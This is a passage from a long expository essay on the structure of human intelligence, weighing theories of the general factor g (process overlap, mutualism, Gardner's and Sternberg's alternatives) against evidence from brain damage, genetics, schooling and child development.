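Kovacs and Conway revived Thomson's idea in 2016 under the name process overlap theory. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) explain that each test draws on several executive processes and on processes specific to one kind of content, such as words or shapes. The executive processes direct attention and are useful for any kind of content. Thomson sampled all his elements equally. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* points out that in process overlap theory, tests sample the executive processes more often than the specific ones. All tests therefore correlate, but two verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with a spatial test. Burgoyne (2022) gives this as the reason similar tests form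 clusters.

The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck. A person must succeed at both the executive and the specific part of a problem, and strength in one can't make up for failure in the other. If someone has a 50% chance of managing the executive part of a verbal puzzle, even a perfect vocabulary can't raise the chance of a correct answer above 50%. Weak executive processes will hold a person back on every test, so g should be strongest among people with low ability. This would account for Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Kovacs and Conway simulated scores from their model, which includes no single general ability, and the data still fitted a model with a general factor at the top.

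*The Wiring of Intelligence* (2019) starts from facts and procedures instead of broad abilities. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, explain the idea with arithmetic. Each addition problem a child has met is a node in that child's network, either mastered or not. Problems the child solves by the same procedure are linked, and linked nodes must be in the same state, so a correct procedure produces a cluster of mastered problems and a faulty one a cluster of errors.

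To see why this leads to positive correlations, suppose two nodes are linked in 40% of children, and each child has a 50% chance of mastering each node. Children with the link always master both nodes or neither, and half of the other children do so by chance. So 70% of children (0.4 + 0.6/2) master both or neither, and the correlation between the nodes is 0.4. Savi and colleagues cite a proof that the positive manifold always arises in networks of this kind. But the proof covers only fixed networks, so it may not hold when nodes and links come and go, as they must when a child learns.

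### Brain damage and working memory

Since several models produce the same correlations, researchers need other kinds of evidence to choose between them, such as the effects of brain damage. If a single capacity causes g, damage to that capacity should lower scores on every test, and most on the tests with the highest g loadings.

Brain damage often impairs some abilities and spares others. Jensen and Eysenck treated this as evidence against Thomson's theory, because harm to shared elements should affect many tests at once. But a single capacity doesn't explain selective damage either, so defenders of g have to attribute it to factors specific to each test. Shalizi, following the philosopher Clark Glymour, adds that patients with brain damage have revealed many narrow connections between abilities, none of them predicted by factor analysis. Mutualism explains selective damage better, because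 two abilities that helped each other grow during childhood may work independently in an adult, so an injury can destroy one and spare the other.

Gläscher and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping*, studied 241 patients with brain damage and linked low g scores to damage in a limited network of frontal and parietal regions and the fibres that connect them. This is evidence against the view that g depends equally on the whole brain. It doesn't distinguish a single capacity from process overlap, because damage to several executive processes that most tests share would also lower scores on most tests.

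Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is one of the most popular candidates for the basis of g. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports an experiment in which people solved pattern puzzles while a second task occupied part of their working memory. They did worse when the second task occupied the part that directs attention, but not when it only filled their storage for sounds or images. Process overlap theory predicts this result, which is better evidence about causes than a correlation would be because the researchers manipulated working memory directly.

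*The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* (2024) presents a difficulty for the theory. It analysed several executive tasks and found only one common factor, which it interprets as the speed at which people take in information. If this is right, the supposedly separate executive processes may be a single general property, much like the one Kovacs and Conway set out to replace. But a common factor among executive tasks could itself be a by-product, for the same reasons as g.

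### Shared genes

Differences in intelligence are partly heritable, and defenders of g sometimes treat this as evidence that g is real. Shalizi replies that a meaningless sum can also be heritable. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, but that sum isn't a trait anyone needs to explain. Likewise, if each of Thomson's elements is heritable, their total will be heritable.

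A more informative question is whether the same genes affect different abilities. In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits inferred from molecular data*, de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) examined DNA and scores on seven tests. A genetic general factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance, ranging from 9% for one test to 95% for another. This substantial overlap counts against any theory that treats abilities as genetically separate.

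Mutualism can also produce this overlap. Suppose a gene in the simulation with 16 abilities directly raises the limit on only one of them. By the equation above, each of the other 15 will rise by one sixth as much as that ability does, so the gene will correlate with all 16.

Scores on tests with higher loadings on g also tend to be more heritable, which Jensen thought important. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce the pattern, but only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly (between 0.01 and 0.09), which concedes a small role to a common cause. A stricter test would be whether individual genetic variants affect each ability in proportion to its loading on g, as they must if they act only through g. De la Fuente and colleagues found some variants that act broadly and others tied to particular tests.

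### Training and schooling

If people could raise g, they would improve on every test, including tests they had never practised. Practice usually has narrower effects. For example, training with digits left people's memory for letters unchanged. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 87 publications on working-memory training and found no convincing evidence that it improves reasoning, verbal ability or arithmetic when the comparison group also receives some kind of training.

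This result is a problem for the idea that working memory causes g, since improving a cause should improve its effects. But training may teach people tricks for particular tasks without enlarging their working memory. The result also counts slightly against mutualism, because in the simulation a lasting increase in the limit on one ability would spread to the others, although the effect on each would be small and slow to develop.

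School has larger effects. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tested whether the gain is in g with data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of varied tests at about 70. Among people with similar scores at 11, those with more schooling did better on some of the later tests, and the best explanation was that education had improved particular skills directly, without raising g. Because the researchers did not assign people's schooling, other differences between the groups could have contributed.

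Average scores have also risen by roughly one standard deviation per generation, which is called the Flynn effect. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive manifold weakened. A group's average and the correlations within it can change separately, so g may have risen too. But the weaker correlations fit better with growth in particular skills than with uniform improvement.

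The combined evidence from training and schooling is the hardest to reconcile with the view that g is a single capacity. Defenders of this view can reply that g is real but, much like adult height, hard to change in people who already live in good conditions.

### Differences between people and one person's mind

Borsboom and colleagues used the example of Einstein's IQ to argue that even if researchers found a single cause of the differences between people, it might not be a capacity at work within each person. The reason is that a person's score on any day is their usual level plus that day's deviation. Testing many people once mainly shows how their usual levels on different tests correlate, but reveals very little about how one person's scores rise and fall together from day to day.

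The pattern across people can even be the opposite of the pattern within one person. People who type fast usually make fewer mistakes than slow typists, because they are more skilled. But if any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. A psychologist who knew only the first pattern might wrongly conclude that people would make fewer mistakes by typing faster.

Something similar could be true of g. In the mutualism model, three people may have the same high general score, one because of an excellent memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they have no serious weakness. The factor could still identify a real cause of differences between people, but that cause needn't be a part of anyone's mind.

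We could safely infer from the group to the individual if development were ergodic, that is, if differences between people at one time had the same structure as changes within a person over time. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, tested this in four studies of children in Greek-speaking schools and found that it does not hold in general. In one study, they tested children aged about 6 to 11 three times, a year apart. The relations among the tests hardly changed, but the children who improved across many tasks in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, children aged 5 to 7 had 30 sessions of attention training, and their skills were much less closely linked within each child than across the group.

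## Abilities that intelligence tests may leave out

The competing explanations of g all accept that scores on mental tests correlate. A different objection is that g looks general only because psychologists use a narrow range of tests. If every test in a battery involves words, numbers or shapes, their common factor may have little to do with music, tact or good judgement.

Critics who say that intelligence tests leave out some abilities may mean that g doesn't exist, that it exists but is incomplete, or that the word "intelligence" should cover more than the tests do. The best-known are L. L. Thurstone, Howard Gardner, Robert Sternberg and Keith Stanovich. None of them has shown that g doesn't exist, but there is good evidence that it is incomplete.

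An ability can correlate with g and still add information. If the correlation is r, the ability's standard deviation among people with the same g is √(1 − r²) times its standard deviation in the whole population. That is 95% if r is 0.3, 87% if r is 0.5, and 71% if r is 0.7.

### Thurstone's primary abilities

In 1938, Thurstone analysed the scores of 240 university students on 56 tests and found no need for a general factor. He instead described the students in terms of seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, number, inductive reasoning, memory, spatial ability and perceptual speed. *The Intelligent Attitude* notes that many later intelligence tests measured some combination of these.

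Thurstone wanted each test to load on as few factors as possible, and at first he also required the factors to be uncorrelated. These two aims conflict. Suppose verbal tests correlate with one another at 0.6, as do spatial tests, and any verbal test correlates with any spatial test at 0.3. With two uncorrelated factors, each verbal test must load at about 0.75 on the verbal factor and 0.20 on the spatial one to reproduce these correlations. For each verbal test to load only on the verbal factor, at about 0.77, the two factors must correlate at 0.5.

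Thurstone chose to let the factors correlate. In 1941, he and Thelma Thurstone published a study of 60 tests taken by 710 schoolchildren, and found a second-order general factor behind the correlations among the primary abilities. He accepted that this might be Spearman's g. The narrow range of ability among his university students had probably weakened g in that group. Thurstone's lasting achievement was to show that g leaves out a lot of structure, which the CHC model keeps as its middle layer.

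### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, began by asking what abilities people needed to excel at chess, music, athletics or politics. The chapter *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner, 2011) lists eight relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using one's body), naturalistic (telling plants, animals and other natural things apart), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself).

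Gardner judges a candidate by eight criteria:

- Some people, such as prodigies or stroke patients, have it or lack it in relative isolation.
- It has its own basis in the brain.
- It develops along its own path.
- It has an evolutionary history, with forerunners in other species.
- People can express it in symbols, as musicians do with notation.
- Evidence from mental tests supports it.
- Experiments can separate it from other intelligences.
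- It has a core set of mental processes for handling its kind of information.

Applying these criteria takes judgement, and the critic White has argued that a psychologist with a different background would have produced a different list of intelligences. Davis and colleagues defend the process as systematic but grant that it involves some subjectivity. For example, they reject humour as a separate intelligence because a comedian can combine logic with a feel for the audience.

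Even an ability that meets the first criterion could correlate with the others. A person can break an arm without hurting a leg, yet people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. Gardner excludes attention from his list because he requires an intelligence to deal with a specific kind of content, and attention helps with every kind. But if it does, differences in people's attention will make the intelligences correlate, much as process overlap theory predicts.

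According to Waterhouse's *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (2023), Gardner once accepted that significant correlations among his proposed intelligences would undermine their independence. In *Beyond g* (2006), Visser, Ashton and Vernon looked for such correlations by giving 200 people two tests of each intelligence and a separate measure of general ability. All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with general ability, and the results showed a large general factor. One of the two tests with the highest loadings on that factor was a naturalistic classification task, from a domain Gardner had added to his list because he thought it distinct.

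The musical and bodily tests, and one of the intrapersonal tests, did not correlate significantly with general ability. In a sample of 200, a correlation must be at least about 0.14 to be significant, so these tests could still be weakly related to it. *Are Mathematical and Musical Abilities Related Beyond Intelligence* reports that telling melodies apart correlated with all three parts of an intelligence test, while perceiving a beat correlated with none. The difference may arise because the melody task demands more working memory.

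Gardner replied that Visser and colleagues had found a general factor because their tests relied on language and logic. This reply is weaker than it seems, because they used nonverbal measures for most of the intelligences, and the wording of a test produces correlations only if test-takers differ in how well they handle it. Visser and colleagues also asked Gardner to supply better tests, but Waterhouse reports that there are still no standard tests of his intelligences.

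Waterhouse describes a study that gave 294 children a conventional aptitude battery and tasks that Gardner's team had developed. All of Gardner's intelligences loaded on one factor and the battery's subtests loaded on another, with no general factor across the two. As Waterhouse argues, this is evidence that the intelligences aren't independent. But it also gives some support to Gardner's complaint that conventional tests miss something, unless the two factors only reflect different ways of testing and scoring.

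Gardner's supporters also point to people's uneven profiles of strengths and weaknesses. In *Multiple Intelligences Go to School*, Gardner and Hatch looked for such profiles in children as young as four. But uneven profiles are compatible with a strong g. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, the average gap between a person's scores on them is 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 points on an IQ scale.

The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that people have eight independent intelligences, but not the milder claim that they have several partly distinct abilities. Most researchers who study mental tests already accept the milder claim, as Education Next's *Reframing the Mind* notes. Davis and colleagues write that Gardner never denied that g exists or that it is useful for some purposes. Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. We can't decide from correlations whether to call a dancer's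 control of movement intelligence, but it is a real and valuable ability either way.

### Sternberg's three abilities

Sternberg divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. He designed the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test to measure them. A creative problem on the test might involve a newly invented arithmetic operation, and a practical one might involve planning a route on a map.

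Researchers disagree about what the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test measures. Sternberg, Castejón and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test*, compared several models using the scores of 3,278 students in the United States, Finland and Spain. They concluded that a model based on Sternberg's theory fitted best, though not perfectly. Koke and Vernon (2003), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (STAT) as a measure of academic achievement*, pointed out that scores on the test were significantly correlated with general intelligence in data Sternberg had published in 1996.

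Chooi, Long and Thompson (2014) concluded in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g* that the test measures g. Their final g model scored 0.91 on an index of fit where values above 0.90 are adequate, compared with 0.88 for a model that placed the three abilities beneath g. The difference is small, and they had modified the g model, which may have given it an advantage. The three abilities also accounted for 22% of the variation in college grades, compared with 14% for the final g model. But three predictors usually account for more variation than one, even if the extra two mostly capture chance patterns.

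In his defence, Sternberg argues that the three abilities should correlate. *Measuring Reasoning about Teaching for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines* explains that, in his theory, people use the same mental components for all three, but apply them to different situations. The theory is therefore consistent with a positive manifold, but almost any positive correlation would fit it, because the size of the correlation depends on how much those situations overlap.

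Sternberg's broader point about creativity is easier to defend. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* discusses the possibility that intelligence is necessary for high creativity but not sufficient. This would explain why the two correlate even though many people with high IQs do little creative work. Wanting a broader measure than IQ is therefore reasonable, but results from Sternberg's test have not established that there are three separate abilities.

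### Stanovich and rational thinking

Stanovich argues that intelligence tests miss rational thinking, which includes weighing evidence fairly and choosing actions that serve one's goals. He often illustrates it with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know, because they aren't told whether Anne is married.

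Some reasoning problems require people to consider two possibilities, and most people can solve them once someone tells them to do so. Intelligence tests make it obvious that each question needs careful thought, but in ordinary life people have to notice this for themselves. Stanovich therefore thinks that IQ measures how well people can reason when prompted, and is a weaker measure of whether they will do so unprompted.

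Cognitive ability seems to be a poor predictor of some biases but a good predictor of rational thinking as a whole. In 2008, Stanovich and Richard West reported that several biases had little or no correlation with students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test that is a good proxy for IQ. One was myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own opinion. But in 2016, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a test of rational thinking with 20 subtests. In a sample of more than 700 people, the total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7.

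These results are compatible, because weak correlations can add up. Suppose each of 20 subtests correlates with IQ at only 0.3, and with each of the other subtests at 0.15. The total score then correlates with IQ at

20 × 0.3 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) = 0.68

The total score correlates more strongly with IQ than the subtests do, because what the subtests share with IQ accumulates while their peculiarities largely cancel out. Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation further. If both scores had a reliability of 0.85, a correlation of 0.7 would become 0.82.

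*Cognitive Rationality Is Heritable and Lies under General Cognitive Ability* (Bates, 2024) places rationality under general intelligence (g), as one of the abilities it covers. Stanovich could accept this and still be right that intelligence tests are incomplete. Even if IQ and rational thinking correlated at 0.7, people with the same IQ would vary in rational thinking 71% as much as people in general do. His case is strongest for particular habits such as myside bias, which an employer or voter could not infer from an IQ score.

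### Whether the tests measure learning

Gottfredson's definition of intelligence includes learning, and one of Binet's original aims was to assess schoolchildren's ability to learn. Yet most intelligence tests score how well a person solves problems in one sitting. A vocabulary test measures the result of past learning, but someone may know many words because they learn fast or because they have read for thousands of hours. To measure learning directly, psychologists must teach people something new and record how they improve.

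Early studies of learning and intelligence found little or no relationship between them. In *Learning of three-term contingencies correlates with Raven scores*, Williams and Pearlberg (2006) suggested a reason by comparing tasks of different complexity. College students learned simple lists of words and a harder list, in which each word had three partners and the correct one depended on which key they pressed. The rate of learning on the harder list correlated at about 0.5 with scores on Raven's matrices, a difficult set of pattern puzzles. Learning the simple lists did not correlate significantly with those scores.

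Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009), in *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*, gave similar tasks to 169 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective English college. Each task had 30 associations to learn, and the students went through them four times:

| Round | Hard task: average score | Hard task: correlation with g | Simple task: average score | Simple task: correlation with g |
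|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.19 | 11.9 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 0.34 | 20.5 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 0.33 | 24.1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 0.33 | 25.8 | 0.29 |

A factor common to the two learning tasks correlated with g at 0.45, compared with 0.48 for working memory and 0.38 for processing speed. Each of the three predicted g independently of the others, and together they accounted for 40% of its variance. Task complexity mattered less than in the earlier experiment, since total scores on the hard and simple tasks correlated with Raven's matrices at 0.32 and 0.31.

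A total score, however, mixes how much people improve with how well they do from the start. The correlation between g and improvement is the last round's correlation with g times that round's standard deviation, minus the same product for the first round, all divided by the standard deviation of the improvement. Using Kaufman and colleagues' published figures, this is about 0.28 for the hard task and 0.08 for the simple one. So complexity does seem to matter for improvement, although part of the difference is because many students were near the maximum score on the simple task and had little room to improve.

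This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In two studies, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2007) measured people's initial level on verbal and spatial tasks separately from their later learning. People differed reliably in how much they learned, but neither fluid nor crystallized intelligence was associated with those differences. Learning on the verbal task didn't correlate significantly with learning on the spatial one either, although initial levels did. This is evidence against a single general learning ability, at least for simple material that people learn by repetition.

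Complex learning may depend more on g because it creates interference. When a word has three partners, each partner makes the other two harder to recall. *The Relation Between Complex Associative Learning and Fluid Intelligence* (Davies, 2011) investigated this explanation. The novelty of a task may also matter. Flaim and Blaisdell cite a study in which children learned which picture led to a reward, and how well they learned was unrelated to their IQ. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that years of schooling make such tasks routine for people, while a similar task may be new to a pigeon.

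Learning and reasoning may also strengthen each other, as the mutualism model predicts. PsyPost describes a study that followed children over several years. When children did better than their own usual level at learning associations one year, they tended to make larger gains in fluid intelligence the next. Higher than usual fluid intelligence also tended to precede larger gains in learning associations.

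All these experiments concern deliberate memorizing, mostly over minutes or hours. Learning a language or a trade takes months, and may depend more on interest and persistence. The close correlation between g and academic achievement suggests that g matters for learning over years, but schooling also raises IQ scores. A test of g therefore predicts moderately well how fast someone will learn complex material, but poorly how much they will gain from practising something simple.

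## Whether children's minds grow as one ability or several

A ten-year-old does better than a six-year-old on almost every mental test. This may be because one general ability grows and improves all the others, or because many separate abilities grow over the same years. The positive manifold can't tell us which, because it describes how children differ from one another rather than how each child changes with age.

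### Mental age and ratio IQ

Binet measured children's growth and the differences between them on a single scale. Older children solve more problems than younger ones, so he converted a child's score into a mental age, the age at which that score is average. In the Stanford revision, an American version of Binet's test, each year from three to ten had six tasks worth two months each. A child who passed every task up to age six, five for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten had a mental age of six years plus 22 months, or 7 years and 10 months.

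Stern then divided mental age by actual age:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125. A child who is one year behind has an IQ of 67 at age three but 90 at age ten. The difference is reasonable because a year is a larger part of a younger child's development.

The ratio fails in adults because average scores stop rising. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) puts this point somewhere between the ages of 14 and 18. If scores stop rising at 16, an average 40-year-old has a mental age of 16 and an IQ of 40. Testers avoided this by treating everyone over 16 as exactly 16, but that left no sensible way to score able adults. An IQ of 130 would require a mental age of 20.8, but the average 20-year-old scores no higher than the average 16-year-old. The Stanford revision gave arbitrary extra months of mental age for hard tasks, but an adult who passed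 every task still had a mental age of only 19½ and an IQ of 122. A ten-year-old who did the same would have had an IQ of 195.

The ratio of mental age to actual age can mislead even among children. Suppose mental ages have a standard deviation of 1 year among six-year-olds and 1.5 years among twelve-year-olds. A child who stays exactly one standard deviation above average will have an IQ of 117 at six and 113 at twelve, despite keeping the same rank.

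David Wechsler's tests replaced the ratio with a comparison to people of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average for that age) / standard deviation for that age

If 40-year-olds average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, a 40-year-old who scores 60 has an IQ of 115. This works at any age, but the scale no longer shows growth. Mental age also became unreliable. Salvia, Ysseldyke and Lee (1975), in *1972 Revision of the Stanford‐Binet*, pointed out that under the test's new norms, the average mental age of children of a given age no longer equalled that age.

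Anderson argues that mental age and IQ measure different things. A six-year-old with an IQ of 133 and a ten-year-old with an IQ of 80 both have a mental age of eight, but children matched for mental age have different strengths and weaknesses. Anderson thinks this is because children differ from one another mainly in how fast they process information, but improve with age mainly through better executive functions, such as working memory and the ability to suppress a tempting response.

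Part of the evidence comes from inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to tell which of two lines is longer. It correlates with IQ at about 0.5. Among children, inspection time is more closely related to IQ than to mental age, while the reverse is true of reaction time, which also depends on choosing a response. But inspection time also improves with age, which Anderson has to attribute to other demands of the task. The study that found only a common speed factor among executive tasks also makes the two causes harder to separate. The evidence therefore supports having two different measures more strongly than it supports these two particular causes.

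### Stages and separate systems

Jean Piaget, who worked with Simon in Paris as a young man, thought that the mind develops as a whole. In his theory, children pass through four stages, and each stage has a form of reasoning that they apply to every subject. Infants understand the world by looking and acting. From about two, children use words and mental images, but appearances easily mislead them. They think that pouring water from a wide glass into a narrow one increases the amount of water. From about seven they reason logically about concrete things, and from about eleven they can reason about abstract possibilities.

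Some of the evidence against general stages came from Piaget's own work. Children who understand that squashing a ball of clay leaves the same amount of clay often take another two years to understand that its weight hasn't changed either, and even longer to understand this about its volume. If children acquired one general form of reasoning, they should grasp all three at about the same time. Piaget recognised these delays but never explained them well.

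Piaget also underestimated infants. He thought babies younger than about eight months don't know that a hidden object still exists. In 1987, Renée Baillargeon showed babies of about four months a screen that seemed to swing through the space where a hidden box stood. The babies looked at this longer than at a screen that stopped when it reached the box, as if it surprised them.

Findings like this led Elizabeth Spelke and others to propose core knowledge, the theory that infants start life with several separate systems, including ones for objects, for people and other agents, for number and for places. Each system has its own rules and develops at its own pace. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) compares this to the development of chickens, which hatch with elaborate but narrow abilities and mature quickly. She doubts that the theory describes humans,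 whose children depend on adults for so long.

Older children's mistakes are a problem for core knowledge. In an experiment by Neil Berthier and colleagues, a ball rolled behind a screen with four doors and stopped at a wall whose top was visible above the screen. Two-year-olds usually opened the wrong door. If babies know that solid objects can't pass through each other, it is surprising that two-year-olds can't use this to find a ball. Defenders can say that the children have the knowledge but can't yet act on it, while critics can say that babies' longer looks are only weak evidence of knowledge.

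The positive manifold is not evidence against core knowledge, because core systems are supposed to be much the same in every child.

### Whether g weakens with age or ability

The age-differentiation hypothesis holds that children's abilities are strongly correlated at first and become less so as the children get older. Cattell's investment theory predicts this, because children put their general ability into different interests. Mutualism predicts the opposite in early development, because abilities that help one another should become more strongly correlated. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, cite a systematic review of 21 studies that found no clear trend in children and some signs that g strengthens in adolescence.

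Bardach and colleagues then analysed the scores of 17,979 American children, whom researchers had tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade, at about age 11. Their model splits each score into a part due to g and a part due to a skill specific to that kind of test. These are some of the loadings:

| Test | g: start of kindergarten | g: fourth grade | Specific skill: start of kindergarten | Specific skill: fourth grade |
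|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Reading | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Sorting cards by changing rules | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance that the factor accounts for. In mathematics, the specific skill's share rose from almost nothing to 17%, while g's fell only from 77% to 70%. So specific skills came to explain more of the differences between children in particular subjects without g weakening generally, though g's share did fall in the digit task. The card-sorting figures are less reliable because the children switched to a harder, computerised version in second grade, which is when the specific loading jumped. The model also gives each child a single position on g for the whole period, so it can't show whether a child's general ability rose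 or fell relative to others.

*Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* offers a way to reconcile the mixed results. From eight studies of people aged 4 to 85, it concludes that abilities become tied to g at the start of each phase of development and that this tie weakens later in the phase. This could be right, but a theory that allows g to strengthen or weaken depending on the age and the ability is harder to refute.

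Spearman's law of diminishing returns concerns ability rather than age, so it should hold even among people of the same age. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a typical test, which divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on verbal reasoning. The first principal component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. The formula for equally correlated tests converts these percentages to average correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26.

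A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, confirmed Spearman's law of diminishing returns overall. But only slightly more than half of the individual studies directly supported the law, according to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, which adds that critics faulted the meta-analysis for omitting recent studies with newer methods. Results for children are also mixed. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) reports that among British twins tested at 7, 9 and 10, the general factor was always stronger in the less able half, but the difference was mostly too small to be significant. Bardach and colleagues estimated how the influence of g changed with ability for each test on each occasion, and 26 of their 34 estimates supported the law.

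A test that is too easy can produce the same pattern. If the ablest children all get nearly full marks, their scores hardly differ and can't correlate strongly with anything else. The evidence favours a small weakening of g at higher ability, but part of it may come from tests being too easy.

### Whether vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow

In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and pattern puzzles that measure reasoning, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three explanations for the changes in scores. In the first, growth in g alone raises both scores. In the second, which follows Cattell, reasoning helps vocabulary grow, but vocabulary does not help reasoning. In the third, called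 mutualism, each helps the other grow.

The third account fitted best by a wide margin. Among people with the same initial reasoning score, those with a vocabulary one standard deviation larger had reasoning gains 0.20 standard deviations larger. The effect of reasoning on gains in vocabulary was 0.14. A larger vocabulary might help people break a puzzle into parts and remember the rules they find. It might also get them into more demanding classes.

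Kievit and colleagues predicted that the effects would be stronger in younger children, whose abilities change faster. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested this with 227 children at about ages 6, 7 and 8:

| Effect | Ages 14–25 | Ages 6–7 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary on gains in reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
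| Reasoning on gains in vocabulary | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Another study of children aged 7 to 13, *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, used a block puzzle instead of pattern puzzles and found effects between 0.13 and 0.28.

However, these effects may be a statistical illusion. Suppose Anna and Ben get the same score on a reasoning test, but Anna has a much larger vocabulary. Since the two abilities correlate, Anna is probably the better reasoner and was unlucky on the test. On the next test she will probably do better than Ben, even if neither has improved. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more typical ones.

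Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, reanalysed the 2017 data with this in mind. The original effect of 0.203 compares people with the same initial reasoning score. But people with larger vocabularies also tended to start with higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.374), and people with higher initial scores gained less (an effect of −0.602). Taking all this together, the total association between vocabulary and gains in reasoning is

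0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.02

People with larger vocabularies didn't improve more in reasoning overall. Sorjonen and colleagues also ran the analysis backwards in time, which should have changed the sign of a real effect. The estimates stayed weakly positive, though not statistically significant.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't refute mutualism. In the mutualism model, an ability grows more slowly as it nears its limit, so comparing people with the same starting score is reasonable. Kievit and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets in which only g grew, and their method correctly selected the g model in 999 of them. But their simulation doesn't rule out Anna and Ben's situation, in which two stable abilities correlate and the tests measure them imperfectly.

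The same dispute has arisen over learning. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) examined a claim that these two abilities strengthen each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren. They simulated data with the published correlations and fitted five models to them, only one of which supported the claim. To settle the matter, researchers would need to teach vocabulary to randomly chosen children and see whether their reasoning improves.

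### Exploration, exploitation and care

In the summary of her Santa Fe Institute lecture, *Transmission Versus Truth* (2025), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there are several kinds of intelligence and no general intelligence, in people or machines. She says that being good at one kind makes it harder to be good at another. In her account, children explore, adults exploit what they know to get things done, and older people care for the young and pass on culture. She rejects the idea that children simply have less of what adults have.

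Choosing a restaurant illustrates the first trade-off. Your usual place will give you a good meal but teach you nothing, while a new one may be worse but could become your favourite. Exploring makes sense early, when you know little and have many future meals to benefit from what you learn. Gopnik (2019), in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, compares childhood to simulated annealing, a method in which a computer first tries widely different solutions and then gradually narrows its search. A search that began with small improvements could get stuck on a mediocre solution.

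Exploring takes time and energy, so someone else has to provide for the explorer. Gopnik notes that chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat by about age seven, but children in foraging societies take until at least 15. Across many species, a longer childhood tends to go with a larger brain and more reliance on learning.

Gopnik's best-known experiments use a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are put on it. Both children and adults start out thinking that single blocks probably work the box. The experimenters showed some of them that it took a combination of blocks, then gave everyone new blocks and an ambiguous demonstration. Children were much better than adults at applying the unusual combination rule. When the evidence favoured the single-block rule, the two groups did equally well. Her team found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru.

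In another experiment, each block earned a reward or a penalty depending on both its colour and its pattern. After a single penalty, adults tended to assume that, say, all black blocks were bad and stopped trying them, so they never found out that only the striped black ones were bad. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

In a third experiment, participants explained people's behaviour. If Mary and Josie both play on a trampoline but avoid a diving board, the likely reason is that the trampoline is safe, not that the girls are brave. Preschoolers gave the explanation that fitted the evidence, whereas six-year-olds and adults favoured personality even when it didn't fit. Teenagers became more open to unusual explanations of behaviour but less open to unusual explanations of machines. This difference is hard to explain if a general stage of development changes all reasoning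 at once.

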